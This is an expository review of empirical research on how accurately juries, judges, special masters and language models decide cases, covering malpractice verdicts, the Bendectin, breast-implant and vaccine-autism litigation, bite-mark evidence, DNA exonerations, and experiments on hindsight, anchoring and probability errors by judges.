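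Peters later combined the research in *Doctors & Juries* (2007). The table gives his figures for how often patients won at trial, as reported in ABA Journal's *Opening Statements*.

| Reviewers' view of the patient's claim | Taragin and colleagues | Studdert and colleagues | Peters's 2007 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21% | 9% (11 of 117) | 10–20% |
| Uncertain | 30% | not separated | 20–30% |
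| Strong | 42% | 43% (39 of 91) | 50% |

Patients with stronger claims won more often, but even they lost at least half their trials. The 42% and 43% come from reviews with quite different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the figure more believable. The rates for weak claims are harder to interpret. Reviewers who knew that a patient had lost may have been more inclined to find no error, which would make the 9% too low. Taragin's consultants may have excused some bad care, in which case some of the verdicts behind the 21% were correct.

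In Studdert and colleagues' sample, 145 of the 208 verdicts (70%) matched the reviewers' opinion. Always finding for the doctor would have matched it in 56% of cases. A similar share of the claims that ended without a trial, 73%, were paid or unpaid as the reviewers would have expected. But whether a claim was paid is a less strict test of accuracy for settlements than for verdicts. In an article for the Cato Institute (2007), Peters observes that many doctors think a claim with a 35% chance of success should get nothing, although such a claim has real value in a negotiation.

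### How far doctors agree with one another

The reviewers were not always right either. When a second reviewer checked 148 of the claims, agreement on whether there had been an error, measured by kappa, was 0.63 overall, 0.80 for surgery and only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses.

Because 63% of claims involved errors, a kappa of 0.63 means that two reviewers agreed about 83% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 90% of the time by Spencer's formula. A jury that matches such a reviewer in 70% of trials is right in about 75%, if its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. This correction is rough because the claims that went to trial may have been harder to judge than the rest, and knowing the verdict may have drawn some reviewers toward it.

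Doctors disagreed even more in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio and colleagues, 1996), a study of 7,533 ordinary hospital records from New York, each reviewed by two physicians for injuries caused by treatment. The two were in extreme disagreement on 12.9% of the records, while both found an injury in only 10%. Agreement was lowest for failures to diagnose or treat and tended to be higher among physicians with more experience reviewing records.

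### Why doctors win so many of these trials

In the trials that Studdert and colleagues studied, 52 patients lost although the reviewers saw an error, and only 11 won although the reviewers saw none. In several smaller studies that Peters describes, the verdicts that reviewers disputed also tended to favor doctors. Anesthesiologists who read summaries of 12 real jury trials disagreed with five of the verdicts, and in four of those the jury had cleared a doctor whose care the anesthesiologists thought inappropriate.

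Some of the 52 losses were probably not mistakes. Insurers settle most of the claims they expect to lose, and only 10% of the claims involving error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. A claim that looked strong to a reviewer but still went to trial may have had a weakness that was obvious to the lawyers.

Peters also thinks jurors take the burden of proof seriously and find for the doctor when they cannot choose between the experts. Such a verdict can be procedurally accurate even if the doctor made a mistake. Jurors' attitudes probably matter too. In one survey he cites, a third of potential jurors thought people who bring malpractice claims are looking for easy money. *Doctors & Juries* adds that defendants and their experts are better than patients and their experts at persuading juries to reject the view of independent reviewers.

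Judges might correct this tilt, since Peters reports that patients win malpractice trials significantly more often before judges than before juries. Judges would be more accurate than juries if the extra wins went to patients with strong claims. But here too, judges and juries may have heard different kinds of cases.

Malpractice verdicts are also an imperfect test of whether jurors understand technical evidence, because many cases are about something simple, such as a wrong dose, or about whether to believe a witness's account of what happened. Stephen Daniels and Lori Andrews studied 23 trials over oxytocin, a drug that starts or speeds up labor. Patients won 14 of the 16 trials with evidence of a medical reason not to use the drug, and lost six of the other seven. Jurors can follow that sort of evidence without knowing much about obstetrics.

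### The Bendectin verdicts

American juries repeatedly had to decide a harder question, whether Bendectin causes birth defects. By the time the Supreme Court decided *Daubert* in 1993, scientists had published more than 30 studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug causes birth defects in humans. Merrell Dow had stopped selling it in 1983 because of the lawsuits. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name. No study can exclude a tiny risk, but a verdict that Bendectin caused a child's defects was almost certainly factually wrong.

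The families' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical similarity to other drugs, and new analyses of published data. Such evidence is weak without a comparison between mothers who took the drug and mothers who didn't, as Huber and Foster (1997) argue in *Science in the Courts*. They compare judging a diagnosis without background rates to calculating a rectangle's area from the length of one side.

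These are some of the main trials:

| Trial | Jury's verdict | What judges did |
|---|---|---|
| *Oxendine*, Washington, 1983 | $750,000 for the family | The trial judge overturned it, an appeal court restored it in 1986, and a trial judge finally ruled for Merrell Dow in 1996 |
| Joint trial of more than 1,000 claims, Cincinnati, 1985 | For Merrell Dow | An appeal court upheld it in 1988 |
| *Richardson*, Washington, 1986 | $1.16 million for the family | The trial judge overturned it, and an appeal court agreed in 1988 |
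| *Ealy*, Washington, 1987 | $95 million for the family | An appeal court overturned it in 1990 |
| *Havner*, Texas, 1991 | $33.75 million for the family | An intermediate court upheld part of it, and the Texas Supreme Court overturned that part in 1997 |

The Cincinnati jury got the answer right under unusual conditions. It decided only whether the drug could cause the defects, before hearing anything about the company's conduct, and the judge kept visibly disabled children out of the courtroom. Sympathy and anger may therefore explain some of the other verdicts better than confusion does, but one trial is weak evidence for that. Joseph Sanders studied the *Havner* jury and concluded that its understanding was less than ideal. According to Peters, Sanders blamed the judge's instructions and the way the company's lawyers presented their case.

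The judges' record is better than the juries', and it is the strongest evidence in any of the disputes covered here that judges can be more accurate. The appeal court in *Ealy* ruled on the evidence from the 1987 trial, so hindsight doesn't fully explain the difference. But that court also had its own decision in *Richardson* to follow, so it did not have to work out the science from scratch, while the jury had only the witnesses. The early judges in *Oxendine* had less to go on, and they disagreed with each other.

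### Breast implants

Juries had much less science available when they first considered whether silicone breast implants cause diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus. In 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million against the manufacturer Dow Corning. Doctors had described individual patients who fell ill after receiving implants, but nobody had published a large controlled study. The first major one, published by the Mayo Clinic in June 1994, compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who did not and found no increase in these diseases. Two months later an appeal court upheld the Hopkins verdict. It had to review the verdict on the evidence from the 1991 trial.

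By then thousands of women had sued, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995. That October a Nevada jury ordered Dow Chemical, one of Dow Corning's parent companies, to pay about $14 million. In 1996 Judge Robert Jones in Oregon, advised by independent scientists, excluded testimony that implants cause such diseases. Judge Sam Pointer, who managed the federal cases from Alabama, appointed a panel of an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. After two years, the panel reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not support the link. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, reached the same conclusion in 1999.

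On December 31, 1998, the Nevada Supreme Court struck out the punitive damages against Dow Chemical but upheld about $4 million in compensatory damages. Like the court in the Hopkins case, it reviewed the verdict on the trial record rather than on the best science available at the time.

The implant verdicts are harder to check against later science than the Bendectin verdicts. Implants can rupture, and researchers have since linked them, especially those with a textured surface, to a rare lymphoma. Some women also accused the companies of hiding what they knew about the risks. A verdict for a woman with implants could therefore have been right even if the jury was wrong about lupus. The Hopkins jury may also have decided reasonably on the evidence available in 1991. The panel mainly added scientific training and two years to read the studies, and no jury or generalist judge had either.

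### Vaccines and autism

In the United States, claims that a vaccine has injured a child go first to special masters, lawyers who hear only vaccine cases and decide them without a jury. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Three special masters each heard one test case on each of two theories: that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine caused autism in combination with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in other vaccines, and that thimerosal alone caused it. They rejected all three MMR claims in February 2009 and all three claims about thimerosal alone in March 2010. Judges upheld the MMR decisions that families appealed.

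The MMR cases relied heavily on a Dublin laboratory that reported traces of measles virus in the intestines of children with autism. The virus carries its genes as RNA, which the laboratory's test could detect only after a chemical step that converts RNA into DNA. Stephen Bustin, an authority on this kind of test who testified for the government, had found that the laboratory got positive results even when it skipped that step. It must therefore have been detecting DNA from some other source, such as contamination. The special masters, who were lawyers rather than biologists, understood and accepted this argument.

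They also applied a fairly generous standard. An appeal court had ruled in 2005 that families could win without large supporting studies and that close cases should be decided in their favor. But the evidence in these cases was not close. The theory about MMR became famous through a 1998 paper on 12 children, whereas a Danish study of more than 537,000 children found no link in 2002, and the Institute of Medicine rejected both theories in 2004.

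The special masters were right, but they probably did not need their specialization to reach the right answer. In 2007 a generalist trial judge in Baltimore excluded a family's experts on thimerosal and ended the suit, and Maryland's highest court agreed in 2009. But in 2012 a generalist judge in Rimini, Italy, relied on a court-appointed expert and ruled that the MMR vaccine had caused a boy's autism. An appeal court in Bologna overturned the ruling in 2015. The American special masters had rival experts to expose the problems with the Dublin laboratory, and months to read the experts' submissions. No jury considered the same evidence, so nobody knows what one would have decided.

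### Bite marks

Judges were much less careful with a method that helped prosecutors. In bite-mark comparison, a dentist gives an opinion on whether a wound on a victim's skin matches a suspect's teeth. A California appeal court approved such testimony in 1975, although the dentists had no studies showing how often they were right, and courts in other states followed. Skin stretches and swells, and later research found that certified forensic dentists often disagreed about whether a photographed injury was a bite. Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, finds no empirical evidence that the method is valid.

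In 1992, for example, a Phoenix jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after a dentist matched his crooked teeth to marks on the victim. The Arizona Supreme Court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had disclosed some of the bite-mark evidence too late, not because the method was unsound. At the second trial, in 1996, defense experts disputed the match, but the jury convicted him again. The trial judge sentenced him to life instead of death, citing lingering doubt about who the killer was. In 2002 DNA from the victim's clothes pointed to another man, and Krone went free. The judge had been right to doubt the second jury's verdict, but judges had allowed the dentist to testify at both trials.

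A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences criticized the method in 2009, as did a panel of presidential science advisers in 2016. Skene notes that courts remained highly reluctant to exclude long-established forensic methods because of criticism from outside the field. Jurors tend to trust an expert's conclusion too much when nobody can tell them the error rate.

Convictions can make an unreliable forensic method look accurate. Skene retells a story from Judge Jed Rakoff, who in 2008 asked a firearms examiner for the error rate of his method. The examiner said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted." But his testimony had presumably helped to produce those convictions, so they were not an independent check on his method.

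Huber and Foster had argued that rules of evidence apply equally in civil and criminal cases, so a judge who is lenient about evidence from a family suing a drug company will be lenient with a prosecutor too. But judges ended up strict about the evidence in civil suits over Bendectin and lax about bite-mark evidence in criminal cases. One likely reason is that Merrell Dow could pay scientists to examine every claim against it, while few people accused of murder can.

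### DNA tests on old convictions

DNA is the best of the three standards when it applies. If the semen from a rape by a stranger doesn't match the man in prison, he is very probably innocent. In a murder, DNA at the scene may belong to someone uninvolved in the crime, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of innocence.

Most DNA exonerations begin with a prisoner who insists on his innocence and finds a lawyer to help, so they are poor evidence of how common false convictions are. Virginia had a better sample because a state laboratory had kept biological evidence in old case files, whether or not the prisoner later complained. In a 2012 report, John Roman and colleagues at the Urban Institute studied new DNA tests in 634 cases of sexual assault and homicide from 1973 to 1987. In 8–15% of the sexual assault convictions, the tests ruled out the convicted man as the source of the DNA and supported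 his innocence. The figure is 8% if convictions with inconclusive tests are counted as correct, and 15% if they are left out.

Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) found a lower rate among people sentenced to death, whose cases get unusually close attention for years. They estimated that at least 4.1% would be exonerated if all of them stayed under threat of execution. Both rates are too high for false convictions to be freak events. They are also broadly similar to Spencer's model-based estimate that 10% of jury convictions were false, but the crimes, courts and decades differ too much for the similarity to confirm his model.

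Some prisoners had asked judges to review their convictions long before DNA cleared them. In *Judging Innocence* (2008), Brandon Garrett examined the first 200 people exonerated by DNA in the United States. Of the 133 whose appeals produced written decisions, 14% won a reversal. Outside death-penalty cases the rate was 9%, about the same as the 10% in a matched group of other prisoners. Appeal judges are not supposed to retry the facts, so these rates don't fairly measure how well they would judge guilt. But despite their training and experience, they did not pick out the innocent prisoners from the trial record.

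### Counting exonerations after jury and bench trials

The National Registry of Exonerations lists more than 3,600 people exonerated in the United States since 1989, with DNA playing a part in fewer than one in five cases. Many more of them had been convicted by juries than by judges sitting alone. That does not make juries less accurate, because they also try more of the serious cases in which anyone looks for a mistake. In this invented example, juries and judges are equally likely to be wrong when they convict:

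| | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions at trial | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Innocent people among them | 500 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Share of these mistakes that come to light | 18% | 10% |
| **Exonerations** | **90** | **10** |
| Exonerations per 1,000 convictions | 9 | 5 |

Jury convictions have led to nine times as many exonerations as convictions by judges, and nearly twice as many per conviction. The difference in rates arises because lawyers and journalists put more effort into cases with long sentences for murder and rape, which juries decide more often. A fair comparison would need DNA tests on random samples of judge and jury convictions for similar crimes.

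Even that would cover only convictions. American prosecutors cannot retry someone after an acquittal, so nobody has much reason to test the evidence again, and false acquittals stay hidden. An adjudicator who acquitted everyone would never appear in the Registry. Researchers would need to know the verdicts in all the trials, and how many of the acquitted were guilty, to estimate how often each kind of adjudicator convicts the innocent or acquits the guilty.

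### Where judges and specialists had an advantage

The malpractice studies show fairly clearly that juries respond to the strength of the evidence, and they contradict the common complaint that juries punish blameless doctors. But a rate of 70–75% means another adjudicator could do better, and in the Bendectin cases the judges did.

Part of their advantage was that they could answer the question once. If 20 separate juries consider whether a drug causes birth defects and each has a 75% chance of being right, about five will get it wrong, and families with the same claim will get opposite verdicts. A judge can consolidate the cases or follow another court's conclusion. The special masters did something similar with their test cases. Both procedures could also be used with a jury, as the Cincinnati trial showed, so the results do not show that a judge has to make the decision.

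The science panel and the special masters are the best examples of expertise in these disputes, and both reached conclusions that have held up. But they also had much more time and far more published research than the Hopkins jury, so no one can say how much of their accuracy came from knowing the subject.

Courts also spread mistakes by following earlier decisions. The California decision on bite marks made it easier for prosecutors elsewhere to use the method, and some of the people they convicted spent decades in prison. Each wrong verdict about Bendectin, by contrast, applied to one family, and judges eventually overturned all of those in the table.

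## Experiments that give judges and lay people the same problem

The judges in the Bendectin cases did better than the juries, but this does not show that judges handle the same evidence better, because they could also read other courts' rulings. Researchers can test this more directly in experiments by giving judges and lay people the same written case, randomly varying one detail, and measuring how much it changes each group's verdicts. In most of these experiments, judges have made the same kinds of mistakes as lay people, though they have done better on a few problems, mainly those about hindsight or a familiar rule of criminal procedure.

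### Evidence that should not count

Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave the same short case to 88 judges at a 1992 conference for Ohio judges and to 104 jurors from a Cleveland court. In the case, as *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes it, a man poured gasoline from a can onto smoldering leaves and was badly burned. He said the can had exploded because it lacked a wire screen to keep flames out. The manufacturer said that such explosions virtually never happen and that a screen would be useless in a can that small.

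Some participants also read that a federal safety agency had later made the company send its customers a warning and recall letter, and that another judge had ruled the letter inadmissible. Courts exclude such evidence so that companies will not be afraid to fix dangerous products. Among participants who did not know about the letter, none of the judges and 9% of the jurors found the company liable. Among those who knew about it and knew to ignore it, 25% of judges and 27% of jurors did. The letter had a slightly larger effect on the judges, but with only about 30 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

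Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich ran a similar test in 2005 without a lay group. In the case they gave judges, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit, and a waitress thought she had overheard the promise. Some judges also had to decide whether the studio could use a tape of the consultant telling his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Most of these judges correctly excluded the tape as privileged. But only 7 of the 24 who excluded it (29%) then found for the consultant, compared with 25 of the 45 (56%) who were not told about the tape.

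The size of this effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 50 percentage points, and the group of 24 judges was not purely random, because it included only those who chose to exclude the tape.

These judges also may not have become less accurate. Jones had admitted on the tape that nobody promised him the credit, so a verdict for the studio was factually right, although it was procedurally wrong because the judge was supposed to ignore the tape. The recall letter was probably informative too, since a safety agency is unlikely to order a warning about something that can't happen. These experiments therefore show that judges struggle to ignore evidence when instructed to, which is different from struggling to work out what happened.

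Judges did follow the instruction in another of the 2005 cases. Police had kept questioning a robbery suspect after he asked for a lawyer, and he confessed. Judges who excluded the confession convicted him about as often as judges who never knew about it. A confession is at least as persuasive as a recall letter, so the strength of the evidence does not explain the difference between the two cases. Judges may have more practice with this rule, or they may take a suspect's constitutional rights more seriously than a rule that keeps a company's safety notices from being used against it.

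### Knowing how things turned out

Judges showed their largest advantage in a test of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. *What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) gave a case about a railroad to 277 mock jurors and 95 state judges. Safety regulators had ordered the railroad to stop running freight trains on a stretch of track until it made repairs. Some participants had to decide whether to lift the order. Others learned that the railroad had legally kept running trains and that an accident had polluted a river. They had to decide whether the railroad had been reckless enough to pay punitive damages.

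| Share deciding against the railroad | Before any accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors | 33% | 67% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% |

The increase among mock jurors is far too large to be due to chance. The increase among judges is not statistically significant, but Hastie and Viscusi think it would have been significant in a larger sample.

The judges' beliefs shifted more than their verdicts did. Both groups rated a serious accident nearly twice as probable when they knew that one had happened, although they had been told to estimate the risk as it had looked beforehand. Hastie and Viscusi suggest that, despite this bias, the judges applied the legal standard for punitive damages more strictly.

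They also compared the verdicts with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of preventing it. The accident caused $24 million in losses and the repairs would have cost $2.3 million, so skipping the repairs was negligent if the chance of an accident was above 9.6%. Recklessness is worse than negligence, and the judges required a higher risk for it. Those who ruled against the railroad all thought the expected loss was more than 3.6 times the cost of the repairs, so they put the chance of an accident above about 35%.

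Hastie and Viscusi reduced the loss to $240,000 for some mock jurors. The repairs were then not worth making under Hand's formula, even if an accident was certain. Yet 66% of these jurors still ruled against the railroad, compared with 68% of those who read about the $24 million loss. This suggests that the jurors paid little attention to costs. However, the jurors' instructions defined recklessness as a conscious disregard of a grave danger and did not mention Hand's formula. A juror who thought that no company should run trains on track that regulators had condemned was not necessarily misreading the law.

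The judges were also an unusual group, because they had signed up for a course in law and economics, a field that uses formulas like Hand's. They answered before the teaching began, but may already have been sympathetic to that approach. Exxon paid for part of the research while it was appealing a jury's $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The experiment is still good evidence that these judges' verdicts depended less on hindsight, but weaker evidence that their low rate of punitive damages was correct.

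Judges have shown hindsight bias in other tasks. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges on five common errors of judgment. To test for hindsight bias, they asked the judges to read about a lawsuit and its appeal and say which result they would have predicted. The judges were much more likely to choose a result if they had been told it was the real one.

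But hindsight has had little effect on judges' rulings about police searches. A judge may have to decide whether police have probable cause (good enough grounds) for a search before it happens, when police ask for a warrant, or afterward, when the defendant objects to the use of the drugs they found as evidence. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011) reports experiments in which the same three researchers gave about 900 judges one version or the other. Judges who knew that the search had succeeded thought success had been more likely, but they were no more willing to find probable cause. As in the railroad case, knowing the outcome changed their beliefs more than their rulings. Many precedents on probable cause deal with particular facts, such as an informant's tip or a smell of drugs, and a judge who works through them may rely less on an overall impression of risk.

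### Damages and irrelevant numbers

Roselle Wissler, Allen Hart and Michael Saks (1999) asked jurors, judges and lawyers to read about injured people, rate the severity of each injury and set damages for harms such as pain and disability. The groups had broadly similar ideas about what made an injury worse, but all of them found it harder to turn severity into dollars. No body of precedent sets the value of a lost leg, for example, and nobody knows the correct amount, so this kind of study can show only how consistent people are and what they base their awards on.

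Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, and a test for it can detect a mistake even when no correct amount is known. The legal news site Above the Law reproduces the test that the magistrate judges took in 2001. In it, a company's delivery truck with faulty brakes hit an electrician, who will never walk again. One group of judges only said how much they would award him. The other group first ruled on the company's request to dismiss the suit on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal case. The request was absurd given his injuries. The 66 judges who never saw the request awarded an average of $1.25 million, and the 50 who saw it awarded an average of $882,000, or 29% less.

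The three researchers say on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that offering judges a second number to offset the first doesn't work, because people tend to focus on one of the two. They think well-designed constraints such as sentencing guidelines can limit the damage. If so, the same guidelines might also help laypeople.

### Probability

The magistrate judges did somewhat better on two of the five errors than lay people had in earlier research. One was framing, or treating the same choice differently when it is described as a loss instead of a gain. The other was the inverse fallacy, or confusing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true with the probability that the claim is true given the evidence.

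To test for the inverse fallacy, the researchers described a barrel that had rolled out of a warehouse and injured someone. In the problem, workers secure one barrel in 1,000 badly. A badly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time. The researchers asked the judges how likely it was that the workers had been negligent. Out of 100,000 barrels, 100 are badly secured, and 90 of those break loose. The other 99,900 are properly secured, and 999 of those break loose. The probability of negligence is therefore 90 out of the 1,089 barrels that break loose, or about 8%.

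About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%, and about as many chose 76–100%, probably because they took the 90% figure to be the answer. This result is more useful than most in this field because the problem has a right answer. But the researchers compared the judges with people who had solved different problems in other studies, so the judges' advantage is uncertain. (DNA evidence raises the same difficulty, and researchers have studied it separately.)

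Even people who calculate a probability correctly may refuse to base a verdict on it. Gary Wells (1992) gave students and experienced trial judges versions of a case in which a bus had caused an accident and its ownership was in question. In one version, the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on that road. In another, a witness whose records were right 80% of the time identified a Blue bus. Students and judges alike thought the company was about equally likely to be responsible in both versions, but they were much less willing to hold it liable in the first. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, call this the Wells effect.

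If the 80% figure is right in both versions, always finding Blue liable would be factually accurate in 80% of such cases, and always refusing to do so in only 20%. But American courts have routinely held that statistics like these are not enough on their own, as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a case about an unidentified bus. The refusal may therefore be procedurally accurate. The students, who had no legal training, reached the courts' position as readily as the judges did.

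### Specialist judges and general reasoning

Specialist judges have done little better on tests of this kind. In *Inside the Bankruptcy Judge's Mind*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2006) tested judges who hear only bankruptcy cases. In one problem, the judge had to set a new interest rate on a bankrupt person's truck loan. The Supreme Court had indicated that the judge should start from the rate banks charge their best customers and add something for risk, so the original rate on the loan was irrelevant. Judges who saw that it had been 21% set the new rate about one percentage point higher than judges who did not. The bankruptcy judges resisted some other biases, but the researchers found no general advantage over generalists.

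In *The "Hidden Judiciary"* (2009), the same team reported similar results for administrative law judges, who work inside government agencies and decide disputes over matters such as disability benefits. These judges also took a three-question reasoning test that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

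On a test of three arithmetic questions, the administrative law judges averaged 1.3 correct answers, and Florida trial judges in an earlier study averaged 1.2. The roughly 3,400 people Frederick tested, mostly university students, also averaged 1.2. Some of those students attended very selective universities, so judges may still do better than the average juror. The test is narrow, but the results don't suggest that judges reason exceptionally well.

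Differences in ability among lay people do seem to matter. In *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011), 1,318 adults eligible for jury service decided five short written cases. The study treated the cases like an exam with no answer key, and used statistical models of test results to estimate each case's correct verdict and difficulty, and each person's ability. The verdicts identified as correct were consistently the ones that the judge's instructions on the law required. More able people chose them substantially more often.

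The method itself may produce part of this link. If the model infers both ability and the correct verdicts from the same answers, people who share a popular misunderstanding could be rated as able because they agree with one another. Shared mistakes can cause similar errors in Spencer's latent-class models. The match with the judge's instructions makes this less likely, but it also means that the study measured procedural accuracy, since invented cases have no true facts beyond what is written.

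The study suggests that ability may matter more than attitudes, because a juror's feelings about corporations affect only some trials, while ability affects all of them. None of the participants were judges, so the result is about reasoning ability, not legal training. If it holds in real trials, a court might gain as much from choosing more able jurors as from replacing the jury with a judge of average ability. Judge Posner's list of possible reforms would allow courts to choose jurors this way.

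### How far written cases resemble trials

Most of these judges spent a few minutes on a page or two of text at a conference and knew that nobody would win or lose money because of their answers. In a real trial they could take weeks and ask for briefs. A lawyer for the railroad would warn them about hindsight, and a lawyer for the electrician would tell them to disregard the $75,000. The experiments left out most of the adversarial process, which is supposed to correct such mistakes.

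That makes the size of the effects a poor guide to real trials, but it affects judges and lay people alike. The lack of deliberation makes the experiments less realistic for jurors than for judges, who normally decide alone. The railroad experiment compared judges with individual citizens, and a jury of 12 might have been more or less affected by hindsight than its members were on their own.

Researchers chose most of the problems because people were already known to get them wrong, so they were not a random sample of a judge's work either. A judge who is vulnerable to anchoring may still decide most cases correctly, since many verdicts do not depend on a number. The experiments can show that legal experience does not remove a bias, but they cannot show how many verdicts the bias changes.

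The cases in these experiments also involve very little science. The gasoline can case is the closest to a technical dispute, and even there the participants read only one sentence about the company's tests and heard from no experts. Testing whether judges are better than lay people at telling good research from bad requires separate experiments.

### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier run with 31 US federal judges. (Eric Posner, a law professor, is the son of Judge Richard Posner, whose views on evidence appear above.) The judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had no clear effect. GPT-4o, like law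 students in the same experiment, was influenced by precedent but not clearly by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

The 31 judges were divided among four versions of the case, only about eight per version, so a moderate effect of precedent could have gone unnoticed. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran asked the newer GPT-5 which state's law applied to a car accident, a more technical question that federal judges had also answered. GPT-5 made no legal errors, while the judges made some even when the law was a clear rule, and possibly more when it was a flexible standard.

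Both experiments measure adherence to law, which is one part of procedural accuracy. Neither required the model to resolve disputed facts, assess a witness or choose between experts. Posner and Saran also doubt that following the law more closely makes the model a better judge, since it decided like students whom most people would consider unqualified to be judges. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes Posner and Saran's argument that a willingness to depart from rules can be a strength in a judge. That view is reasonable when a rule produces an injustice, but harder to defend when the departure depends on how likable the defendant seems.

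*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the offenders in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which it calls a conservative benchmark. Averaging cancels out individual judges' quirks but preserves any bias they share. If an irrelevant number in the file had pushed all 123 toward longer sentences, a model that ignored it would have scored worse than one that made the same mistake.

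## Can judges and jurors tell sound research from unsound?

In experiments where an expert's testimony rests on either a sound study or a flawed one, judges, lawyers and mock jurors have mostly given the two the same weight. Mock jurors often notice a missing comparison group, but they and most judges miss subtler flaws. Hearing an opposing expert usually makes jurors trust experts less without helping them tell which study is better.

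### What judges know about science

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges about the gatekeeping role that *Daubert* describes. The judges overwhelmingly supported this role, whichever admissibility standard their state used. But only 5% clearly understood falsifiability (whether a test could in principle prove a claim wrong), and only 4% clearly understood error rates.

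Many of the judges knew they were poorly prepared. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments* (Austin, 2013) reports that 91% thought their gatekeeping role appropriate, but only 52% thought their education had equipped them for it. They did much better on the two criteria that concern other scientists' opinions, with 71% understanding peer review and 81% understanding general acceptance. They disagreed about whether the Supreme Court meant *Daubert* to make expert testimony harder to admit (32%), easier (23%) or neither (36%). Even so, *Eyes Wide Shut* (Moreno) reports that 94% said the decision was of some or great value to them.

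The survey dates from 1998, and it was a hard test because a judge in a real case can read the lawyers' briefs before applying a term like "falsifiability". But law schools do not seem to have closed the gap since then. When Garrett and colleagues looked for forensic science courses at American law schools in 2019 and 2020, they found just 43. Austin also cites an earlier study, from 1988, in which psychology graduate students' statistical reasoning improved over three years but law students' did not.

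Garrett, Gardner and colleagues surveyed 164 judges from 39 states for *Judges and forensic science education* (2021). All had attended programs at the National Judicial College, so they may have been more interested in training than most judges. Only 29.6% reported more than a week of training in forensic science, according to a summary by CSAFE, a publicly funded research center (*Judges and Forensic Science Education*, 2025). The judges considered DNA the most reliable forensic evidence and bite marks and shoeprints the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but much less than lay people. This is one of the few signs that judges know more than jurors about the quality of scientific evidence.

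Judges seldom mention error rates when they exclude an expert. In a 1998 survey of 303 federal judges that Austin describes, the most common reasons were that the testimony was irrelevant (47%) or the expert unqualified (42%). Judges cited a problem with falsifiability or error rates in fewer than 2% of cases. But in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, Meixner and Seidman Diamond (2014) found that judges often consider how a method could go wrong without calling it an error rate, and that this analysis predicted whether they admitted the testimony.

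That is good evidence that judges try to evaluate methods themselves, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because a judge who has already decided to exclude an expert is likely to write about the weaknesses of the expert's method. Checking whether the judge was right requires a case in which someone knows how good the science is.

### Experiments with a planted flaw

In 2009, the psychologists Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and a colleague, Nunez, gave mock jurors a case about sexual harassment at work. The plaintiff's expert described a study of how sexually suggestive advertisements affect men's behavior toward women. Different participants read about different versions of the study:

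- In the sound version, men saw either suggestive or ordinary advertisements, chosen at random. A woman who did not know which ones they had seen then interviewed them.
- In the version with no control group, all the men saw suggestive advertisements, so there was nothing to compare their behavior with.
- In the version with a confound, one woman interviewed the men who had seen suggestive advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest. Any difference in the men's behavior could have been due to the interviewer.
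- In the version with experimenter bias, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have influenced the results.

Everything else in the case was the same. People are "sensitive" to a flaw if they give the flawed study less weight than the sound one. This method lets researchers measure sensitivity without knowing who ought to win.

In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff had earlier asked Florida judges to decide whether to admit similar testimony.

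| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it | Judges who gave the flaw as a reason to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17% | – |
| No control group | 11% | 8% |
| Confound | 17% | 13% |
| Experimenter bias | 24% | 9% |

The differences in the first column were not statistically significant, and the version with experimenter bias did best. Telling judges that a peer-reviewed journal had published the study made no difference either.

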